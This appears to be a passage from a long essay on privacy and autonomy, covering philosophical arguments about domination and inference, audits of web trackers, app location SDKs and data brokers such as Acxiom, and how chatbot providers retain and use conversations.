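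Whether the attempt works also matters. If a company tries to manipulate Ines and fails, it may have treated her with contempt, but she has still acted on her own reasons. In 2019, Vold and Whittlestone described the evidence on effectiveness as mixed. Later experiments need separate treatment.

### Power that nobody uses

The argument from domination comes from republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy. Its best-known modern defenders, Philip Pettit and Quentin Skinner, hold that a person is unfree whenever someone else dominates her, even if he is kind and leaves her alone, because she can choose as she likes only while his kindness lasts. Many liberals, by contrast, consider her free until someone interferes or threatens to.

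Roberts applies this to privacy with an example about browsing history. Someone reads the record of the websites a man has visited, finds something shameful and tells a friend, and a third person overhears. Nobody does anything further. If the man knows what has happened, a liberal can explain the harm in Roessler's way, since he will now behave with the others' knowledge in mind. If he never finds out, that explanation fails, and so does any explanation in terms of interference. Yet most people think he has suffered a harm. Roberts's account covers both versions:

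1. A person is less free if others have a power to interfere in her choices that she does not control.
2. People who hold damaging information about her, and whom nothing restrains, have such a power.
3. So she is less free once they have the information, even if they never use it and she never learns of it.

Sceptics deny that the unused power is a harm. *Privacy, Surveillance, and Law*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, discusses a stranger who has photographs of a woman. It argues that the intrusion itself does her no practical harm, though it may distress her for a while. If the stranger blackmails her or publishes the pictures, she has "a different and stronger grievance". On this view, what republicans call domination is a risk of a future wrong, and its seriousness depends on how likely that wrong is.

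Roberts can reply that the probability of interference doesn't measure the woman's dependence on the stranger. If he is good-natured, he probably won't interfere, but her options still vary with his mood, which she has no say in. Robert Goodin, a critic of republicanism, argues that liberals who care about freedom from interference should care just as much about how secure that freedom is. If he is right, the two sides disagree more about how to describe the woman's position than about the position itself.

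Showing that someone is dominated does not yet show that he is less autonomous. The man who never learns about the overheard conversation reflects and decides exactly as he did before, but other people could now stop him from carrying out his decisions. Pettit treats autonomy as a richer ideal than non-domination, and expects people to look after their own autonomy once nobody dominates them. So domination reduces autonomy only if autonomy includes being able to act without someone else's permission. That seems a reasonable reading of self-government, but it is a choice about how to define autonomy, not an empirical finding.

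The second premise also limits the argument. A list of Ines's lunches gives the supermarket very little power over her, but a record of her clinic visits might give someone a great deal. Power must also be unchecked to count as domination. For Roberts, citizens check it by helping to make the rules on who may collect and use information. An official who looks up a record under rules that citizens had a real chance to shape does not dominate them. The remedy for domination is therefore political, and it might leave a lot of data in the hands of organisations that answer to the public.

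Thomson imagines an X-ray device that can see through walls. Menges holds that its inventor infringes nobody's right to privacy while the device is off, since no information flows. A republican theorist can agree and still object that the inventor now has the power to watch his neighbours whenever he chooses.

### Fewer options

Pettit distinguishes three ways of interfering with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a worse one (for instance, by attaching a penalty), and misrepresenting it. Personal data makes the first two easier. Roberts mentions a group of British construction companies that kept a secret file on about 3,200 supposed troublemakers, which hurt their chances of work in the industry. A person needs a reasonable range of options to live a life of her own making. Organisations that hold her data can leave her with too few by removing options or making them worse.

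William Simon, writing in Boston Review, thinks much of this is fair. Lenders who use credit histories well can lend more cheaply on average, so information that keeps one borrower from getting a loan helps others get one. He would ban the use of data that reflects long-standing subordination by race, gender and the like, but his reason is the subordination itself, and he sees no need for a broad right to privacy.

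He also defends Pennsylvania State University, which charged employees $100 a month if they refused to take part in a health programme. Staff had objected to the programme's questionnaire, partly because it asked about problems in their marriages. The university based the charge on the average extra health costs of people who did not take part. In Simon's view, the protesters were asking colleagues who answered to subsidise those who did not. In Pettit's terms, the university had replaced the option of not answering with a more expensive version of it.

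The construction workers could make the obvious reply to Simon that a borrower can usually find out about a poor credit history and dispute it, but nobody can dispute an entry in a secret file. This complaint is strong, but it concerns power and fairness more than the number of jobs open to a worker. Whether a refusal damages his autonomy depends on what other jobs he can get. An electrician can try another firm if one turns him down, but he may have to give up his trade if the whole industry does.

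### Thomson's reduction

Judith Jarvis Thomson's objection would undercut all five arguments if they are arguments for a right to privacy. She held in 1975 that there is no separate right to privacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes her as a reductionist, someone who thinks that privacy claims are really claims of other kinds. On her view, "the right to privacy" names a cluster of rights, and other rights can explain each of them. A person who looks at someone else's hidden picture violates a property right. A person who eavesdrops violates the speaker's right not to be listened to, which is one of the speaker's rights over her own person.

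Commercial data is a hard case for Thomson. The record of Ines's purchases is arguably the supermarket's property, and no employee has looked at her or listened to her. If the supermarket infers an illness from the record, it is unclear which of her property rights or rights over her person it has violated. Thomson could conclude that Ines has no complaint, or add a right not to have others infer one's illnesses. But the natural explanation of what this new right has in common with the right not to be overheard is that both protect privacy.

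In any case, her thesis is about rights. The arguments about inhibition and manipulation concern how people are affected when others know things about them, and those effects would be the same even if the right to privacy were a branch of property law.

### The secret watcher and the patient in a coma

Two further cases, both described in Bülow's *Pluralism about the Value of Privacy* (2011), seem to show that a violation of privacy need not affect autonomy. In James Moor's case, a man secretly searches another man's financial, medical and criminal records and installs cameras in his home. He watches the other man's life for entertainment, but tells nobody and does nothing else, and the victim never suspects. Moor finds this disturbing but thinks the victim's autonomy is intact, and concludes that privacy matters because people need security. Beatrice von Silva-Tarouca Larsen considers a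 patient in a coma, who cannot make autonomous decisions but still has a claim to privacy. She concludes that privacy rests on human dignity.

Bülow replies that both authors assume, without giving a reason, that privacy has a single source of value. The cases show at most that autonomy is not the only reason to respect privacy. On his pluralist view, several such reasons can apply to one case. He uses dignity to explain what people owe the patient, security to explain why nobody should leave personal data where a stalker might find it, and autonomy to explain what is wrong with surveillance that changes how people behave.

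One could also deny that the watcher leaves his victim's autonomy intact. Menges would point out that information reaches the watcher regardless of what the victim cares about. Roberts would say that the watcher has acquired power over him. One might add that the victim makes choices in his own home based on the false belief that he is alone. These replies work less well for the patient in a coma, who is making no choices, so pluralism is the simpler answer to the two cases.

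### Self-government

The arguments so far concern the autonomy of individuals. Mokrosinska thinks this focus is why privacy so often loses in court and in politics. Alan Westin and Stanley Benn defended privacy as a shelter from society, and when judges weigh one person's privacy against public security or free speech, which seem to benefit everyone, privacy looks inessential.

Mokrosinska argues that privacy is also a condition of political autonomy, which people have when they live only under laws they can accept as their own. Citizens who disagree deeply about religion and morality can all have this autonomy only if they justify laws to one another with reasons everyone could accept, a practice philosophers call public justification. It requires people to leave some of their convictions, and some facts about themselves and others, out of political argument. Mokrosinska regards this mutual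 restraint as a form of privacy. The restraint becomes a duty as well as a right, because a citizen who demands a law purely on the basis of his faith may undermine the autonomy of those who do not share it.

If the argument succeeds, a judge can no longer treat privacy as a merely personal interest. But the argument depends on a contested theory of politics, and many religious citizens would say that this theory requires them to keep their best reasons out of political debate. The argument also covers only a small part of the problem. Mokrosinska notes that these norms do not bind people in civil society (clubs, churches and professions), and it is hard to see how they would apply to data collected through a loyalty card.

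In *Privacy in Public*, Stahl (2020) defends the privacy of people who are trying to attract attention. In January 2015, police officers photographed individual protesters at a Black Lives Matter demonstration in New York's Grand Central Station. The protesters wanted the public to see and hear them, so most accounts of privacy imply that they had little to complain about.

Stahl imagines a speaker at an environmental protest. Passers-by consider whether her argument is right, while plainclothes officers in the crowd record it as evidence of what she believes and might do next. If she knows this, she has a reason to choose her words partly with the officers in mind, since the record may affect how the authorities treat her later. Her audience can work this out too, so they can no longer be sure that she means what she says, even if she does, and her argument loses some of its force. With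 less trust, citizens are less able to settle public questions by exchanging reasons, which Stahl counts as a loss of collective freedom.

Unlike a chilling effect, this can happen even when everyone keeps talking. It does not arise in the same way when a ministry asks how many people support a policy, because the ministry has no interest in who they are. Stahl goes further, saying that in severe cases surveillance silences the speaker because listeners stop treating her words as the argument she intended. That claim relies on a disputed theory of language. On the dominant view, a speaker has made her argument as long as the audience recognises that she meant to.

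One objection is that audiences already suspect political speakers of being calculating, so a few police officers taking notes may add little to that suspicion. Stahl accepts that the damage depends on how likely surveillance is and what the speaker has at stake. He is concerned with systematic monitoring and records that last for years, and doesn't claim that an occasional police presence does much harm.

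### Privacy as a shelter for abuse

Feminist critics, beginning with Catharine MacKinnon, argue that liberal states kept violence against women off the political agenda by declaring the home private, and so left husbands free to exploit and abuse their wives. MacKinnon wanted to abolish the private sphere, while others, including Anita Allen and Roessler, wanted to redraw its boundaries.

Mokrosinska's theory looks especially vulnerable to feminist criticism. It makes private whatever citizens cannot justify to one another, so sexism, which nobody can justify to women, would seem to count as private. She replies that under her preferred version of public justification, nobody fixes in advance which subjects are private. Feminists can bring domestic life into political debate, and it stays there unless someone meets their objections with reasons that others can accept. She adds that even where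 family life is private, the state may step in to prevent harm or protect equal citizenship, so privacy never covers violence.

The answers deal with the law better than with what happens in practice, because a rule that privacy does not cover violence is of little use if the privacy of the home prevents anyone from finding out about the violence. The criticism does not refute any of the five arguments, since an abused woman may badly need privacy herself, above all from the man who abuses her. But it does show that more privacy does not always mean more autonomy, because one person's control over information can reduce another person's autonomy.

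### Simon's case for being seen

Simon goes further than the feminist critics and argues that people often gain from being observed. He borrows the phrase "eyes on the street" from Jane Jacobs, who wrote about cities, to describe how strangers in a lively neighbourhood keep an eye on one another. They will intervene if someone is in danger but otherwise do not judge, and this makes people more willing to go to new places and try new things. According to the argument about inhibition, being observed should make people less willing to do so.

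Simon also denies that people grow by controlling their image. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Darcy leaves an estate where everyone sees him as he wishes, and faces gossip and Elizabeth Bennet's blunt account of his character. He becomes a better and happier man. Simon concludes from the novel that nobody should have full control over what others know about them.

Darcy, however, hears what Elizabeth thinks of him and can answer her, and people on a busy street can see who is looking. If a company gives Ines a health score that she never learns about, she can't see who is judging her or respond. Simon grants that electronic surveillance is not quite the same as Jacobs's watchful street, but thinks it shares the important feature of offering protection without censorious judgement. That may be true of a camera in a car park, but the purpose of a profile that sorts people into good and bad risks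 is to judge them.

Simon is more convincing when he argues that observation can serve the republican aim of checking power. Prisoners and their lawyers ask for more cameras in prisons because recordings restrain violent guards. A camera that photographs only drivers who run a red light records less than a police officer at the same junction would see, and it leaves no room for an officer to let friends off. The police may also need surveillance powers to catch people who publish intimate recordings of others, and Simon expects better policing to have a "warming effect" on people who would otherwise keep quiet for fear of private aggression.

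Simon also claims that electronic surveillance is free of unconscious bias, and that anyone can understand it fully once the algorithm is public. These claims hold for the red-light camera but not for a statistical model trained on past decisions, which can reproduce the prejudices in those decisions and which even its makers may not understand.

### What the arguments assume about the world

Menges's argument needs the least evidence. If his definitions are right, a person has less autonomy over what others know as soon as those others learn something against her settled wishes. The other arguments all depend on claims about how people or organisations behave.

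| Argument | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Forming a self | People with very little control over what others can find out fail to develop, or lose, a robust sense of who they are |
| Inhibition | People who know or suspect that others hold information about them give up lawful things they would otherwise have done |
| Manipulation | Messages based on personal data bypass people's own reasons more often than messages that are the same for everyone |
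| Domination | Someone holds data that he could use against a person, and nothing effective restrains him |
| Options | Organisations act on the data, and the people they turn down have few decent alternatives |
| Collective self-government | Speakers and listeners expect surveillance, and trust one another's arguments less because of it |

Researchers can test the premises about inhibition and manipulation by comparing people who are observed, or who receive tailored messages, with people who aren't. Raising children without privacy as an experiment would be unethical, so the evidence on self-formation will probably remain indirect. Establishing domination requires finding out who holds which data, what they could do with it and who could stop them.

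## What audits of websites, apps and data brokers show about tracking and exchange

Ines handed over the card, so she knows the supermarket has a list of her purchases, but she has never heard of most of the other organisations that hold data about her. Researchers identify these organisations by visiting thousands of websites with automated browsers, recording what a phone transmits while its apps run, and helping people request their files from data brokers, and a few researchers have bought the data themselves.

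### From a click to a broker's file

Suppose Ines opens an article about stomach ulcers on a news site. Her browser requests the page from the site's server, and code in the page makes the browser fetch more files from other companies, known as third parties. One supplies a font, another a video, and an advertising firm supplies an invisible image. Each company receives her IP address (the number identifying her internet connection), her browser type and usually the name of the site she is on.

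To connect this visit with earlier ones, the advertising firm usually uses a cookie, a short piece of text that a server asks the browser to store and send back on later visits. Sites need cookies to keep people logged in. But if the advertising firm stores the value 7f3a in Ines's browser and also has code on a pharmacy's site, the browser sends 7f3a back from both sites, so the firm can add both visits to one record. Firefox, Safari and Brave have restricted or removed these third-party cookies. Google announced that it would block them in Chrome, postponed the change several times and finally decided to keep them, according to HTTP Archive (2025), a project that regularly crawls the web and publishes measurements.

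A company can also recognise a browser without storing a cookie or anything else that the user could delete. Code in the page can read the time zone, the screen size, the available fonts and the way the device draws a test image. This combination, known as a browser fingerprint, may be rare enough to identify the browser. Suppose one browser in 20 shares Ines's time zone, one in 50 her screen size and one in 200 her fonts. If these features were independent, only one browser in 20 × 50 × 200 = 200,000 would share all three. They aren't fully independent, since people in one country often buy the same laptops, so the combination would be more common than that, but a tracker can compensate by reading more features.

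While the page loads, the site auctions the advertising space beside the article Ines is reading. The law article *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law*, first published in 2022, explains this automated process, which the industry calls real-time bidding. The site offers the space through a supply-side platform, which passes the offer to an ad exchange. The exchange then sends a bid request with data about Ines, her device and the page to demand-side platforms, which bid on behalf of advertisers. They use the data to decide how much to bid for the chance to show her an advertisement. The winner shows her one, but the losing bidders also receive the data.

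Sites used to offer their ad space to one exchange at a time. In practice Google's exchange came first, and the others got a chance only if its bid was too low. Many sites now query a lot of exchanges at once and choose the best offer, a method called header bidding. This can earn a site more money, but it also lets more companies learn of each visit. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, an auction can broadcast a person's data to thousands of potential advertisers. Location data brokers have joined auctions partly to collect the data in bid requests.

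At this point each company has its own ID for Ines. The exchange uses 7f3a and one of the bidders uses 912, and neither can use the other's records about her without knowing that both IDs belong to the same browser. So the exchange makes her browser request a tiny file from the bidder's server, with 7f3a in the address. The browser automatically sends the bidder's own cookie, 912, with the request, and the bidder stores the two IDs together. *PriveShield* (2025) explains that a demand-side platform can then identify the same user in later auctions on that exchange.

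Companies can also use an email address to match a person across sites without cookies. If Ines logs in to the news site and the pharmacy with the same address, each company can run it through a hash function, which always turns the same input into the same string of characters. The companies can then match her by comparing the strings, without showing each other her address.

The data finally reaches a data broker. A broker may buy the profiles a shop keeps on its customers, combine them with twenty other files and sell the result, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Explaining data broker*. If the broker holds Ines's email address or cookie number along with her name and home address, it can link the ulcer article to her by name. An advertiser can also buy a segment from the broker, a list of people the broker has put in a category such as "digestive complaints", and bid whenever one of them appears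 in an auction.

Researchers can record the early steps because they happen in a browser the researchers control. From the exchange onwards, the data moves between companies' servers, so researchers have to infer the rest from other evidence.

### What crawlers find on the web

HTTP Archive's *Third Parties*, part of its 2025 annual survey, found that at least 90% of web pages load something from a third party. These third parties could use that connection to track visitors, but some may only be supplying a font. For its privacy chapter, HTTP Archive therefore counts only companies in a public catalogue of known trackers.

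The typical number of third-party domains on a page fell noticeably compared with the year before, especially on less popular sites. This is weak evidence that visitors are tracked less, because the crawler does not scroll or click and so misses files that load only when a visitor does. Tracking has also become harder to detect. A site can give a tracker's server a name within its own domain, such as stats.example-news.com, so that the browser treats it as part of the site. With server-side tracking, the site's own server collects the data and forwards it, so the browser never contacts the tracker.

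Böttger, Khouja and colleagues (2026) set out to measure these less visible methods in *From Third-Party to First-Party*. Automated browsers visited up to 25 pages on each of about 25,000 sites, which ranged from the most popular down to rank 500,000. Four machines made the visits at the same time, two appearing to be in Germany and two in the United States. The browsers accepted every cookie banner but blocked third-party cookies.

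It is hard to tell which of a site's own cookies identify visitors over time. Böttger and colleagues looked for cookies that last more than 90 days, hold at least eight characters and have clearly different values on different machines. These criteria would exclude a cookie that keeps someone logged in only until she closes the browser, and one that records that a visitor has seen a notice, since its value would be the same on every machine. By these criteria, over 54% of the sites used techniques related to first-party or server-side tracking.

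The figure is a good estimate of how many sites have the equipment, with some reservations. The team looked up the purpose of 100 cookies by hand and found that 60% related directly to advertising. Another 33% could be used to follow people between sites but also had other uses, such as keeping out bots, and 7% had no direct connection with tracking. The browsers agreed to everything, so the result describes a visitor who always clicks "accept". Blocking third-party cookies may also have led some sites to use their own instead. Böttger and colleagues did not observe traffic between servers, but assumed that a site with the browser half of such a system also runs the server half. That is plausible, because the browser half would be of little use alone, but the study does not show where any particular visitor's data went.

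The team grouped tracking scripts with nearly identical code, which let them recognise a tracker's script even when a site delivered it under the site's own name. Of the ten groups that browsers requested most often, eight belonged to Google, one to Meta and one to HubSpot, a marketing firm. Only about 8% of requests for such scripts went to the site itself, so most of this code still comes openly from third parties, even when it stores its identifier in the site's own cookie.

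Ad blockers mostly work from lists of known tracker addresses, and two of the most popular lists would have stopped only 27.5% of the script addresses in the study. Böttger and colleagues wrote 181 additional rules, based on telltale patterns in the addresses, and blocked 63% more requests than the existing lists did, with little damage to the pages. Even if Ines installs a blocker, which is about as much as anyone could expect her to do for her privacy, a good deal of tracking still gets through.

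### What apps send

A phone's advertising identifier lets companies track its owner across apps, much as a third-party cookie lets them track a person across websites. The operating system assigns this number to the device, and every app with access to it reads the same one, so companies can combine data from a weather app with data from a game. Owners who know about the identifier can reset or withhold it.

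Trackers get into apps through software development kits, or SDKs, which are packages of ready-made code. A developer can earn money from advertising by installing an advertising company's SDK. In the summer of 2026, EFF studied what these SDKs do with location on Android phones. When a user lets an app see her location, every SDK in the app gets the same access, because Android has no separate permission for SDKs. With precise permission, the app and its SDKs can locate the phone to within about 50 metres, and sometimes to within 3 metres. With approximate permission, they can narrow its location to an area of about 3 square kilometres.

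EFF read the instructions that dozens of advertising companies give to developers. Four of the companies (InMobi, BidMachine, Verve and Huawei) described SDKs that collect location by default whenever the app has permission. InMobi advised developers to ask users for precise location even though an app might not need it, and said that ad space sold with location data usually brings in more money. Developers tend to leave default settings unchanged, so these defaults affect how much location data is collected.

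EFF also recorded the data that apps sent, since documentation can be wrong. Its staff connected a test phone to a computer that could decrypt the phone's traffic, ran apps that contained BidMachine's SDK, and looked for coordinates. Two apps, QR Scanner (more than 50 million downloads) and GPS Speedometer (more than 10 million), sent BidMachine the phone's precise location. Neither app told the user or asked first, and neither app's page in Google's app store listed location among the data it might share. BidMachine had stated in its documentation that it did not collect precise location. After EFF contacted the company, it corrected the documentation but did not change the default setting. BidMachine told EFF that it receives location only if the user has given the app permission, and that the apps' publishers are responsible for consent.

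The reply is accurate about the permission, but a speedometer app cannot work without location data. Its user agreed to let it measure her speed, and she could not allow that without also allowing other uses of her location.

Verve told EFF that its SDK takes only an approximate location from the mobile or Wi-Fi network and then makes it less precise. EFF checked Verve's published code and confirmed that the SDK rounds the coordinates to two decimal places. The rounded coordinates can still place a phone within an area of about 1.3 square kilometres, and repeated readings would reveal a routine, but they are much less revealing than a location precise enough to show a visit to a particular clinic.

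Two apps are a small sample. Pixalate (2026) analysed the code of 698 SDKs and flagged more than 60 as built to broadcast precise location without any disclosure that it could detect. By its count, up to 89,224 apps contain the flagged SDKs. Pixalate monitors advertising fraud and has a commercial interest in such findings. Inspecting code can cover far more products than recording traffic can, but it shows only what a program can do, while EFF's recordings prove that the coordinates left the phone.

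The best evidence about where such data ends up comes from a 2025 hack of Gravy Analytics, a location data broker. The stolen data pointed to thousands of apps as possible sources. When journalists contacted the developers, many said they had never heard of Gravy Analytics or had no dealings with it. They may well have been telling the truth, because a broker can collect data from ad auctions without an agreement with the app. If so, the developers didn't control the exchange either, and Ines would have learned nothing about it by asking one of them.

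### The Acxiom files

People can also trace the exchange of data by asking brokers what they have received about them. The Markup's *Who's buying your personal data* (2026) describes the largest recent exercise of this kind. The Markup and CalMatters, two American newsrooms, carried out the investigation with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports, which encouraged people to request their files under new state privacy laws. More than 100 files had come back by September 2026. The journalists concentrated on Acxiom, a broker based in Arkansas, because of its size and because it answered in detail.

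Across these files, Acxiom had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Some were typical marketing predictions, such as the likelihood, on a scale up to 100, that a person would spend money at Nike or was in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Others covered people's bodies and circumstances, including their alcohol use, their body mass index, the ages and genders of their children, and whether they had enough to eat. Acxiom also rated how likely people were to have a regular doctor, get a mammogram or be able to pay their medical bills.

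The companion piece, The Markup's *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them* (2026), describes where brokers get this information. They buy or collect public records, commercial databases and other brokers' files. They usually have no access to medical records or bank accounts, so they estimate a person's health and wealth from where they live, what they have bought and what similar people are like. Brokers can also hold the person's phone advertising identifier, television tracking number, home IP address and car identification number. Clients can use these identifiers to connect a file to someone's behaviour online, which makes the chain from Ines's click to a broker's file a practical possibility.

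Tracey Reed, who works for a nonprofit organisation in Oregon, received 58 pages. The pages listed a supposed history of her income, jobs, education, online shopping and gifts to charity, along with the latitude and longitude of where Acxiom thought she lived. Reed said much of the information was incorrect, and called such profiles "a guide for how to squeeze this person". Another volunteer's report contained six different guesses at one person's age.

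Nobody has published an error rate for the whole collection, and for many entries an error would be hard to define. Reed can say that a job or an address is wrong, but if Acxiom gives her a 60% chance of buying a certain car, that estimate isn't wrong merely because she doesn't buy it. A company that guesses one person's age six times is far from all-knowing. Still, the errors in Reed's file did not keep it off the market, and she could hardly have corrected them before she knew they existed.

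The privacy experts The Markup interviewed thought the list of buyers was the most revealing part. Minnesota and Oregon are among the states that require companies to name the businesses they sell personal data to, whereas most disclosure rules have required only a category, such as "financial services". Reed's file listed dozens of buyers, and the files together named more than 100, including the insurers GEICO and State Farm, the banks Citi, JPMorgan Chase and US Bank, the drug company Janssen, and General Motors and Disney.

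An earlier request shows how much this depends on the law. The journalist Natasha Singer sent Acxiom a form and a cheque for $5, and got back a list of some of her previous addresses. According to her account, reposted on the website PogoWasRight, the company let consumers see only data used to check risks, such as bankruptcies and prison records, not the details that marketers might use to judge them.

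Requests have a weakness as a method of audit because the company under investigation supplies the evidence. When Acxiom answered questions from American lawmakers some years ago, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, praised the detail but said it was hard to know what the company had left out. Many companies do not answer properly. Consumer Reports' *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* reports that a quarter of companies and a third of data brokers failed to fulfil the requests in its project. In WBUR's *Why it's so hard to access your data from companies* (2026), the Wired reporter Reece Rogers, who approached 100 companies, described his efforts as unsuccessful. California's deletion platform lists 575 brokers, according to Rijo, so Acxiom may look unusually intrusive partly because it disclosed more than most. The people who request their files are also volunteers,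 and their files may not be typical.

Researchers can also audit data brokers by buying from them, since a broker has good reason to show customers what it sells. Sherman et al. (2023), in *Data Brokers and the Sale of Data on US Military Personnel*, contacted 12 US brokers about data on soldiers and veterans and bought from three of them. Several brokers sent lists of hundreds of personal characteristics to choose from, and one dataset on the market was titled "Hard Core Military Families". A purchase proves that a stranger can obtain the data, but it covers only a few brokers at one point in time and does not show who else has bought the same list.

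### What the buyers do with it

Acxiom's list of buyers doesn't show why each company wanted the data. State Farm might buy a profile to decide who gets a brochure or how much to charge, and these uses would affect Ines's options very differently. The Markup points out that a bank can use a profile to offer someone a better or worse credit card bonus, but the volunteers' files do not record whether any bank did this to them.

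Acxiom describes its products as marketing tools that help clients advertise, find new customers and improve their offers. It says each client must sign a contract governing how it uses the data. The people described in the data are not parties to these contracts and cannot check whether anyone enforces them. The contracts may still restrain buyers quite well, but for someone worried about domination, they are a weak check on either the buyer or the seller.

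Consumer Reports disclosed that its membership department uses information from data brokers, including Acxiom, to estimate people's interests and how likely they are to join. It said that it does not use the information to set prices or pass it back to brokers. A large share of the trade is probably this routine and mostly harmless, although this is the buyer's own description.

Other recipients have more power over people. According to Consumer Watchdog, an American advocacy group, the broker Experian told one requester that it takes location data from phone apps and discloses it to recipients including "law enforcement" and "insurance companies". *The Government Uses Targeted Advertising to Track Your Location* (Cohen and Hongo, March 2026) describes a US Customs and Border Protection document, obtained by the news site 404 Media, in which the agency acknowledged using location data from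 the advertising system to track phones. Crawls and traffic recordings could not have revealed this, because it concerns what officials did after they received the data. Evidence of how data is used nearly always comes from leaks, lawsuits and official papers, so the cases need separate treatment.

### AI assistants

When Ines asks a chatbot whether her medicine could be making her tired, she tells its operator more than the news site could guess from her visit to an article about ulcers. Her question contains the symptom, the medicine and the worry, in her own words. The methods described so far also reveal less about chatbots. A researcher who records the traffic may find trackers on the chatbot's page, but the conversation itself goes to the company Ines meant to send it to, and the recording can't show what that company then does with it on its own servers. The public evidence consists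 mainly of what providers have announced and what courts have made them do.

Providers normally store conversations so that users can return to them. Many assistants also have a memory, which saves facts from one conversation for use in others. In April 2025, OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory to draw on a user's past chats as well as a list of saved facts. If Ines mentions in March that she is tired, this may therefore shape the advice she gets about a holiday in July. Deleting the March conversation does not delete a fact that the assistant has saved separately. The memory is useful to her for the same reason that a profile is useful to an advertiser, though she can at least view and edit the list of saved facts.

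A provider may be unable to delete a user's data for reasons that neither of them chose. OpenAI normally removed deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 an American court ordered it to preserve them as evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The obligation to keep newly deleted chats lasted until September, and most users had no say in it.

Chatbot providers also use conversations to train their next models. OpenAI has done this with chats from personal accounts unless the user switches it off. Anthropic, which had previously not trained on such chats by default, asked its users in August 2025 to choose, with the switch already set to "on". It keeps the conversations of users who agree for up to five years, and those of users who refuse for 30 days in most cases. A user who clicks through the notice without reading it has formally consented to both the training and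 the longer retention.

In October 2025, Meta announced that it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the posts and advertisements they see on Facebook and Instagram, starting that December in most countries. It said it would not target advertisements using conversations about subjects such as health, religion or politics. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a test of advertisements in ChatGPT for American users of its free and cheapest paid versions. It promised not to sell their data to advertisers or show advertisers their conversations, though it would match the advertisements to what they were discussing. Providers often revise such terms, so these policies may have changed since they were announced.

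If OpenAI keeps its promise, advertisers pay it to pick the audience and conversations never leave its servers, so no exchange takes place. This is better for Ines than an auction that sends her data to many bidders, but it also removes the one step that outsiders have learned to observe. She would have to rely on OpenAI to say how it chose an advertisement for her and whether a conversation about her health influenced the choice.

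A promise not to sell data is also hard to rely on if the company is up for sale. In October 2026, 39 American states and the District of Columbia called for a privacy ombudsman to examine what would happen to the user data of the chatbot service Character.ai in a bankruptcy sale. Rijo (2026), in *39 states and DC say Character.ai user data needs a privacy ombudsman*, reports that the data concerns 12 million users, including minors. The states joined an objection by the US Trustee, who supervises bankruptcy cases, and complained that it was unclear whether the sale would cover the whole platform.

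## Whether inferring an undisclosed fact violates privacy

If the supermarket estimates Ines's health from her shopping, as data brokers do, it may become fairly sure of something she never told it. Philosophers disagree about whether this violates her right to privacy. Knowing how a company can become so sure, and whose data it needs, makes the dispute easier to follow.

### From 2% to 89%

Suppose that 2% of the supermarket's customers have a certain stomach disease. Of those who have it, 60% buy antacids every week. Of those who don't, only 3% do. (These are invented numbers, but the method is standard.)

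Out of 10,000 customers, 200 have the disease, and 120 of them buy antacids weekly. The other 9,800 are healthy, but 294 of them also buy antacids weekly. So 414 customers show the pattern, and 120 of those are ill:

120 / (120 + 294) ≈ 29%

If Ines buys antacids every week, the probability that she has the disease is therefore 29% rather than 2%. Now suppose she has also switched to decaffeinated coffee, and that this clue is equally strong: 60% of ill customers have switched, and 3% of healthy ones. Suppose too that the clues are independent, meaning that antacid buyers are no more likely to switch than other customers in the same state of health. Of the 120 ill antacid buyers, 72 will have switched, and of the 294 healthy ones, about 9:

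72 / (72 + 8.8) ≈ 89%

Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly. It multiplies the odds of illness before a clue by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is among ill people than among healthy ones. The odds start at 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, and the ratio is 60/3 = 20. One clue makes the odds 20 to 49 (29%), two make them 400 to 49 (89%), and a third clue of the same strength would raise the probability above 99%.

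The 89% figure assumes that the clues are independent, but many healthy people with sensitive stomachs probably buy both antacids and decaf. If 80% of the ill antacid buyers and 30% of the healthy ones have switched to decaf, then 96 ill customers and about 88 healthy ones show both clues, and the probability is only 52%. A model that ignored the correlation would still give 89%. If every antacid buyer drank decaf, the coffee would add no information, and the probability would stay at 29%. Correlation can also make a pair of clues stronger. If 60% of the ill antacid buyers had switched, as before, but only 1% of the healthy ones had, the probability would be 96%.

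How accurate such a guess needs to be depends on what the company uses it for. If only 29% of the customers the supermarket picks out are ill, that may still be accurate enough for sending vouchers. When 89% of them are ill, the supermarket is rarely wrong about the people it picks out, but it has found only 72 of the 200 who have the disease. Customers who don't buy antacids also reveal something about their health, since their probability of having the disease falls from 2% to 0.8%.

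### Why refusing to share does not help

Ines could try to hide her diagnosis or her shopping, but hiding the diagnosis would not change the calculation, because the 60% and the 3% come from other people's data.

The American retailer Target used purchase records to predict which customers were pregnant. *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections* (Barocas and Nissenbaum, 2014) describes how Target examined the purchases of the few customers who used its baby shower registry, identified what was distinctive about those purchases, and searched other customers' records for similar ones. Target could then estimate how likely a woman was to be pregnant even if, unlike the women on the registry, she had not told the company.

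Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the tyranny of the minority, because a few people who agree to disclose something allow others to infer it about everyone who resembles them. The minority can be very small. A random sample of about 370 people with the stomach disease would normally be enough to estimate the 60% to within five percentage points, however many others refused to take part. But the sample has to be representative, and women who sign up for a registry may shop differently from other pregnant women. Barocas and Nissenbaum argue that one person's refusal loses value as the group of people who consent becomes more representative.

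Hiding her shopping would work better. If Ines leaves the card at home and pays cash, the supermarket has nothing to apply the pattern to. But sometimes other people supply both the pattern and the clues about a person.

A social network can sometimes infer facts that people have not disclosed, even about people who are not members. Many members let the network copy the contact lists on their phones, so it may know who a non-member's friends are and what those friends have revealed about themselves. These details can support inferences about the non-member because people's friends tend to resemble them, or to differ from them in regular ways. Sarigol, Garcia and Schweitzer (2014), in *Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon*, used more than 3 million accounts from one network to test whether the network could infer the sexual orientation of members and non-members who had not disclosed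 it. They found this feasible and concluded that disclosure had become a collective decision rather than an individual one.

Predictions about people who have no account are hard to check. Garcia (2017), in *Leaking privacy and shadow profiles in online social networks*, therefore treated people who joined a network late as non-members in its earlier years. He predicted their sexual orientation and relationship status from what existing members had shared. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more members shared their contact lists, and each effect amplified the other. According to Science News' *On social media, privacy is no longer a personal choice*, he could use patterns such as straight women being more likely to be friends with men.

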